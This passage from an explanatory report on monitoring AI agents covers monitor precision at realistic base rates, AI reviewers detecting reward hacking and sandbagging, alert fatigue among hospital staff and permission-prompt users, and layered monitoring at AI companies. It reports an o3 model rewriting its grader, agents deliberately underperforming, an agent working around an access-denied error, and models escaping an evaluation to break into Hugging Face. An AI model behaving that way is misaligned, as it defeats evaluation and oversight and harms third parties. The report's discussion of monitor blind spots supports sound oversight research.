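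The limit on false positives still has to suit the base rate. If 2% of sessions were attacks, a monitor that caught every attack would have a precision of only 17% at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision would be about 50% at a false-positive rate of 2%, the share of sessions that Greenblatt and colleagues allowed for human review in earlier work on controlling AI agents. Recall at a 10% limit is therefore useful for comparing monitors, but high recall at that limit is weak evidence that the alerts would be manageable.

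Some monitors can't meet the limit at any threshold because their scores are too coarse. Pramod and colleagues asked most of their monitors for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If 20% of harmless sessions get a 10, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 20% of harmless sessions. On the hijacking test, the lowest achievable false-positive rate was 63% for one monitor that judged the content of the conversation instead of the agent's actions, and 86% for another. Averaging several scores for the same message produces values in between, but this doesn't help when a harmless session gets a 10 every time.

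A longer scale doesn't necessarily help either. Naagarajan and Streif asked an AI judge to rate the chance of failure from 0 to 100, and it scored 640 of 660 runs at 100, including all 64 successful ones. They then used the probability that the model assigned to the answer "failed", which took 642 different values. This allowed many more thresholds, but the AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing.

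### Flags that come too early or too late

Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had finished, so it didn't matter which step caused the flag. But timing matters if the monitor is supposed to stop the agent. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that carries out the final goal.

Timing the first flag was easy on the hijacking test, where the monitor that rated actions placed it in this window in 95% of harmful sessions. When harmful requests were spread over several messages, that monitor did so in only 43% of sessions, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Both figures are probably too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered the results by about 12 percentage points on average.

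Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers read 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, while in one case nothing harmful had happened. An early flag may therefore be a reasonable warning rather than a mistake, and *PreAct-Bench* treats such warnings as the goal. Responding to an early flag by watching the session more closely does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but stopping the agent interrupts work that has so far been legitimate.

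Early flags from the pattern-matching rules in *StepShield* were mostly luck. Felicia and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the rules' alerts in rogue sessions came before the agent had done anything wrong, on average five steps before. Only 23% came within three steps after the violation began, about what flagging a random step would achieve. For the AI judge, the figure was 89%. Ordinary code was triggering the rules, which is also why they flagged 78% of clean sessions.

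A test that scores whole sessions counts all of these early flags as correct. If only timely flags count, the rules catch about 20% of rogue sessions instead of 86%, and the AI judge catches 85% instead of 95%. Counting only timely flags mainly lowers measured recall, and with it the estimate of how often the monitor could have stopped the agent in time. It hardly changes the total number of false alarms when rogue sessions are rare, because nearly all false alarms then come from clean sessions.

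## AI reviewers that confuse honest failure with cheating

Reward hacking means getting a passing score without doing the task. Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system to solve a programming-contest problem. The model found that it shared a code library with the grader, so it rewrote the scoring function to pass every submission.

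An agent that rewrites its grader is easy to judge, because there is no innocent reason to do that. Many other cases are harder. When an agent reports that it finished a task but the work is wrong, it may have faked the result or made a mistake it didn't notice. Either way, the log contains a score or final report that is better than the work deserves. Honest failures are therefore hard negatives for a monitor (cases that look like cheating but aren't), and they are far more common than cheating.

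### A test on METR's agent logs

Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on agent logs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and described in its *MALT* (2025). The collection includes 103 runs in which agents cheated without being told to, and 1,014 runs that people had checked and found harmless. In another 1,505 runs, an agent sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, because METR told it to.

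The reviewers were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives recall of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

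The ratio depends on how common cheating is. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it implies that about 3.3% of runs are cheating. The share in METR's checked runs is higher (103 of 1,117, or 9%), but METR warns that this is not a base rate, because its staff went looking for misbehaviour. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to several shares of cheating runs.

| Share of runs that are cheating | Precision | False alarms per catch |
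|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (METR's checked runs) | 67% | 0.5 |
| 3.3% (implied by the published ratio) | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 29% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 51 |
| 0.01% (the million-session example) | 0.2% | 510 |

The 2% row is probably the closest to everyday coding work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, though that is not quite the same as reward hacking. Rates on benchmarks can be much higher. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that 30% of solutions on one coding benchmark were hacks, as judged by repeated GPT-5 votes. The rate of cheating may also be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat.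 If so, reviewers' precision will fall too.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim needs a qualification. To estimate the base rate from the share of runs flagged, one has to subtract the false alarms:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

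If the reviewer flags 6.86% of runs, the estimated base rate of cheating is 1.86/93, or 2%. But even when measured on all 1,014 harmless runs, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.5%, so the base rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. If only 0.1% of runs were cheating, the estimate would be nearly worthless. Having people check a random sample of the flagged runs would help a lot, because it measures precision directly.

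### Subtle cheating and deliberate underperformance

The 98% probably overstates how much subtle cheating the reviewers would catch. Hall and Thompson report that the reviewers missed some of the trickier cases, and METR's collection may contain few of those. METR found its examples by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using AI models to classify some of the logs, so the 103 runs don't include any cheating that all of these methods missed.

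Sandbagging is harder to detect than reward hacking because a deliberately bad solution may look just like an honest failure, whereas a rigged grader is visible in the code. METR found that access to the agent's written reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking.

Even 71–81% may be too optimistic for real sandbagging. METR found no natural examples in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. It says the resulting examples were often obvious. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team could read the models' answers, examine their internals and retrain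 them, but it still could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones.

Long logs also seem to be harder to judge than short answers. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 5,021 cases from six collections, one of them METR's. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. For the four strongest models tested on every collection, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two collections of long agent logs than on the rest. The collections differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only reason. With the same threshold of 50 out of 100 for every model, false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate and gave high suspicion scores to many harmless answers. A company that switched reviewers but kept the same threshold could therefore get many times as many false alarms.

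### The same score with and without cheating

None of these tests separates honest failures from honest successes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an artificial task to separate them. An agent had to match customer orders to delivery records and submit a report. It could see its score, which was the share of orders in the report marked complete. It could cheat by leaving unfinished orders out of the report or by marking orders complete without supporting records.

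Three scripted runs, each with six orders, show that the score alone can't distinguish honest failure from cheating. In the honest run, the agent worked through all six orders, got three wrong and marked them all complete. In the second, it did three and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and removed the others from the report. All three runs scored 100%, although only half the work was right in each. To label the runs, a program replayed them, undid the suspected cheat and recalculated the score. The score fell to 50% in the two dishonest runs and stayed at 100% in the honest one.

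The monitors were two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When attempting the task themselves, Gemini completed it in nine of ten attempts, the 8B model in two and the 3B model in none. The monitors judged the runs on up to three levels of evidence. The first was the task and final report, the second added the full log, and the third added a list of what each action had changed. One prompt named the two forbidden actions and counted only those as manipulation. Another defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

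Kezendirane set two criteria before collecting the data. A monitor had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 in telling cheating attempts from honest failures with inflated scores, and flag no more than 20% of all honest failures. The main test used 60 runs by an 8B agent: 14 cheating attempts, 35 honest failures (29 with inflated scores), nine honest successes and two runs that the analysis left out. The table gives results for the fullest evidence.

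| Monitor and prompt | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, named actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, named actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

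Changing the prompt mostly moved the 8B monitor between missing most of the cheating and flagging more than half of the honest failures. Extra evidence didn't help much. With the named-actions prompt, adding the list of changes raised the number of cheating cases it caught from 10 to 13, but also raised its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20. Gemini met the criteria with both prompts, though the same list lowered its recall. The fixed rules did best, unsurprisingly, since they check for the same two actions that the labels are based on.

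A flag from Gemini with the effect prompt multiplied the odds of cheating by about 28, compared with 1.7 for the 8B monitor with the named-actions prompt. If 2% of runs were cheating, precision would be about 37% for Gemini and 3% for the 8B monitor. Gemini's figure is very rough because it rests on one false alarm in 44 honest runs. Its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, which would put its precision anywhere from 77% down to 10%. Gemini also differs from the Llama models in training and design, so the result doesn't prove that its ability at the task made it the better monitor.

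The small monitor's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. Kezendirane ran a further 300 episodes with a 3B agent, which produced 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes. In 160 of the 162 failures, the score was lower than the agent's real progress, because the agent had done work and not marked it complete. With the named-actions prompt, the 8B monitor flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes, so it was flagging ordinary work of all kinds, and failures only somewhat more often.

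Gemini instead missed a trick that neither prompt mentioned. In 30 scripted runs, the agent raised its score by adding orders from outside the task and completing them. Gemini flagged none of the 30, even with the effect prompt, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. A planned replication supplied 25 of these runs, along with 25 honest failures for comparison. With the effect prompt and the full log, Gemini flagged seven of the honest failures, or 28%, so its low false-alarm rate in the main test did not carry over.

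The 8B monitor, given the full log and the named-actions prompt, flagged all 25 of the padded runs and none of the honest ones. But all its explanations described the agent as removing orders, when it had added them. A person who checked such an alert against the log would find the stated reason false and might well dismiss a correct flag.

### When people disagree about a flag

Whether adding orders is cheating is debatable. The agent did the extra work correctly, and a manager might consider it harmless or even helpful. Kezendirane counts it as manipulation because it raises the score without progress on the assigned orders. Under a definition that requires intent, Gemini could be right not to flag it.

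Developers differ on what separates honest failure from cheating. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an AI model for office work, doesn't count ordinary errors as cheating unless the agent uses them to influence its evaluation. Its developers confirm a case only if they can link a specific action to manipulation, and they mark cases with missing evidence "unknown" for a person to review. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an index of coding agents that gives a zero to any attempt that retrieved a reference solution from the web, though a programmer who did that at work might just be saving time. Kezendirane describes a benchmark that counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, even though deliberate exploits are reportedly rare and most of the gap reportedly comes from features that don't work together.

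Knowing the agent's intent would settle some of these cases, but a log may not show it. *Misalignment classifiers* notes that the same wrong answer can be deception from one agent and a mistake from another. METR labels runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left, but says this behaviour can have entirely benign causes. Kezendirane's labels also leave out intent, so they don't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. Reviewers can't safely rely on the agent's own account either. When METR used AI models to investigate agents involved in a hack of the company Hugging Face, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading.

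When experts disagree about what counts as cheating, a monitor's measured precision and recall depend on the definition used. Suppose that of 100 flags, experts agree that 40 are cheating and 30 are honest mistakes, but are split on the other 30. Precision is 40% if the disputed flags count as mistakes and 70% if they count as cheating. Recall changes too, because the broader definition also adds disputed cases that the monitor missed. When misbehaviour is rare, disputed cases can outnumber clear ones. If 0.1% of sessions are clearly cheating and experts disagree about another 1%, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%, depending on the definition.

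Labelling errors have a similar effect. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless but did not check are mislabelled. If so, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on these runs, so METR reports results only for runs that people have checked.

The definition of cheating can also depend on what the flags are for. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests, AI judges and checks for edited test files as ways to detect cheating on programming problems, and found that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the errors that cheating causes or to find every instance. Someone who only wants to keep bad code out of a product can reject faked solutions and honest failures alike, but a team that wants to know whether its agents are dishonest has to tell them apart. That team's results are easier to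 interpret if it reports disputed cases separately.

Gambling operators face the same ambiguity, because heavy play and harmful play can look alike in their records. Gambling researchers can ask the players, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is usually part of the log under review.

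## Hospital sepsis warnings and AI permission prompts: how people respond to frequent alerts

A monitor that sends its flags to people helps only if they read the flags carefully. When alerts are frequent and mostly false, people become less attentive to them, which is called alert fatigue. Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where software warns staff about risky prescriptions, overdue tests and patients who may be getting worse.

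### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The medical-records company Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, a base rate of 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. The counts imply that 843 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had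 to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic had claimed higher accuracy for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

The Michigan study concluded that the model caused a large burden of alert fatigue, but it counted alerts and did not measure how staff responded to them. Better evidence that the alerts bothered staff comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the first COVID-19 cases. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the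 hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

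| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first in all four systems. At the same recall, the first version's precision was only 7% to 14%. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds differed widely, even though each system had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

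Those precision figures count each hospital visit once, but staff may get several alerts about the same patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports precision both ways for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model. Precision was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each true one. It fell to 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when a prediction counted as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours.

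Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. This was probably because early false alarms about patients who later developed sepsis muted the warnings that would have come at the right time.

### How clinicians respond to alerts

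Clinicians dismiss, or override, most of the alerts they get about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 46% to 96%. However, reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides to be appropriate. Doctors often had a good reason, such as knowing the patient had already taken the drug safely.

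A high override rate can therefore be a sensible response to poor alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. But a doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have missed those 28. A high override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors read the alerts and dismissed only the irrelevant ones or dismissed them all unread.

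A better test of fatigue is whether people respond less as alerts increase. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined this using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccines and screening tests, plus about 1,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

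This fits the idea that people stop paying attention when alerts are numerous and uninformative, but the study compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts. Those who got more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less useful. A clinician may also decline a repeated reminder for the same good reason as the first time. Two other results fit the idea less well: the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

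Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time, and found no pattern of declining acceptance for the six new reminders they followed. But in an earlier study that they cite, the response rate for an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

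Whether people appear to respond less to frequent alerts can depend on whether researchers count responses per patient or per alert. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a redesign that raised the number of times an alert appeared from 1.1 to 4.9 per patient. Staff clicked the link in the alert 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so clicks per alert fell by about three quarters. That fall doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue, because a clinician who has already acted on an alert has no reason to click it again. The alert's format also changed, which could have hidden a real drop in attention.

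Studies of wearable devices that track patients' vital signs are less reassuring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* classes 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts as finding mainly negative effects, 14 as positive and four as mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off. People's reports of fatigue may not match their behaviour. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on, but could still miss an important one.

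People who worry about alert fatigue may also choose a threshold that lowers recall. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where clinicians had stopped engaging with an earlier tool because it raised so many false alarms. The hospital set the next model's threshold to avoid repeating this, and recall was 76% instead of the planned 80%.

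### People miss more when targets are rare

Even people who look at every case miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, items in baggage and signs of disease.

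Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

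The radiologists knew that the laboratory readings were for a study, so the two settings differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

When targets are rare, people seem to require more evidence before reporting one, which is like raising a monitor's threshold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from other items.

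The effect may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. It was stronger in experiments that told people after each image whether they were right, and many real jobs don't give that feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets when real ones become scarce. Someone reviewing AI alerts who never learns which judgements were wrong could therefore become either less or more likely to treat an alert as real.

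Some misses also come from haste. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, participants caught many of their own mistakes. But a chance to correct may not help with targets that people hardly ever see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

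Few experiments have used base rates below 1%, but a monitor can raise the rate among the sessions that reviewers see to about 1%. In the million-session example, only 1 session in 10,000 was harmful, but 0.9% of the flagged ones were. If reviewers missed harmful sessions at the radiologists' rate of 30%, they would find 63 of the 90 that the monitor had flagged, and the combined recall would be 63% instead of 90%. The 30% comes from a very different task, so the calculation only illustrates how much human error could matter.

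### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

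A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, including one for a dangerous command. The first reads every prompt and rejects the dangerous command and 29 others that are harmless but unhelpful. The second rejects 30 prompts at random, so both users approve 97%, but the second has only a 3% chance of rejecting the dangerous command. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

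Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, and people may reject a plan because they want something different.

To measure attention directly, a research company working for Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Evans and colleagues had planted mammograms in much the same way. The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

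Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue may explain the difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. Testers also missed about 83% of the early commands, so a decline during the session can't explain most of the misses. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or not recognised the danger.

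Testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code, so the 13.6% may underestimate the rate for people protecting a real project. It is still much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because testers should have rejected every planted command.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without an automated check, the AI's actions would often go unchecked for these users.

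### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without a check, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through it before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous.

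Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial actions.

| | False-positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real unwanted actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

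When the full classifier blocks an action, the odds that the action is dangerous rise about 200-fold. About 17% of blocks would be correct if 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, and about 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would delete or overwrite something, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but possibly worse for those who review every action carefully.

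Some evidence from real use favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

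### When a monitor stops the agent

A false alarm that only notifies a person takes a few minutes of that person's time. If the monitor stops the agent, a false alarm is more disruptive, and how much more depends on what happens next.

In auto mode, a blocked action usually leads to just one retry. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and tries to find a safer way to continue. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session.

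Retries make a 0.4% false-positive rate much easier to tolerate. In a harmless session with 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one false block is about 55%, assuming errors are independent. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail needlessly. With retries, false blocks add less than one extra attempt per session on average. But errors are probably not independent. An agent that needs a particular command may trigger the same false alarm three times in a row and interrupt the user anyway.

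A count of blocks doesn't show whether they were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if the classifier checked about 26 actions per session.

A false alarm can be much more disruptive in OpenAI's system for outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. Someone has to compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do, and may then have to start the task again.

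Suppose allowing a harmful action is 10,000 times as bad as making a user retry unnecessarily. If a false alarm only causes a retry, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.01%. If the user loses the conversation, and that is 100 times as bad as a retry, the threshold is about 1%.

Stopping an agent can also be less useful than it seems. Auto mode checks an action before it runs, but OpenAI's monitor works alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. For some types of request, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent.

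OpenAI states that a flag means the agent's actions need review, but does not prove that the agent went against its instructions. This matters most when the system has already stopped the agent, because a user could easily take the stop as proof of wrongdoing. The alert gives at most a general category of concern, and sometimes no reason, so the developer has to keep enough records to work out what happened.

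## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access some of the company's systems, including the code and documentation behind its safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the company monitored these agents in March 2026. After a session ended, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their output. Within 30 minutes, the monitor assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to staff.

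By then any harm had already happened, so the alerts could only help staff limit the damage and fix the cause. In one case, an agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this, and changed them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. Because a correct flag can help reduce misbehaviour in later sessions too, it justifies tolerating more false alarms.

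### What a low alert count implies

The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of sessions. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one properly.

Even if all those alerts were false, the false-positive rate at that severity would be at most about 0.01%, assuming at least 10 million sessions. This limit doesn't cover low-severity flags, which the count leaves out. It could also be higher, because the alerts are counted in conversations and the total in "trajectories", or runs of an agent. If conversations averaged ten runs each, 10 million runs would be only a million conversations, and the limit would be about 0.1%.

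The alert count puts no lower limit on recall. If 1,000 of 10 million sessions deserved a moderate alert, the monitor could have caught them all, but if 100,000 did, it caught at most 1%. Zhang's study of real coding sessions found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. At that rate, 10 million sessions would include about 200,000 such cases, and 1,000 correct alerts would cover only 0.5% of them. The comparison is loose because OpenAI may reserve moderate alerts for worse conduct, and its staff may give agents different work from the work in the study.

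OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. Its latest monitor made no mistakes in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

The system also did not cover some sessions, which IT Brief UK puts at less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. In 10 million sessions, that could still be nearly 10,000, or about ten times the number of moderate alerts. The gap matters little unless agents misbehave more often in these unusual setups.

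### An evaluation without monitoring

The most serious known incident involving OpenAI's agents happened in a setting that this monitoring didn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead attacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and had reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

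In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had turned off some safeguards for the evaluation so that the results would reflect the models' actual capabilities. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning was also not running during the evaluation.

A monitor's recall applies only to the sessions it reads. Across a whole company, the share of harmful sessions caught is:

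overall recall = share of harmful sessions that are monitored × recall on monitored sessions

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 harmful sessions happen in ordinary coding work, which it monitors, and 40 happen in unmonitored evaluations. A monitor with 90% recall then catches 54 of the 100. The company could still truthfully report that it monitors 99.9% of coding sessions, because that figure excludes evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as one topic in the company's analysis of what went wrong.

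### From probes to people

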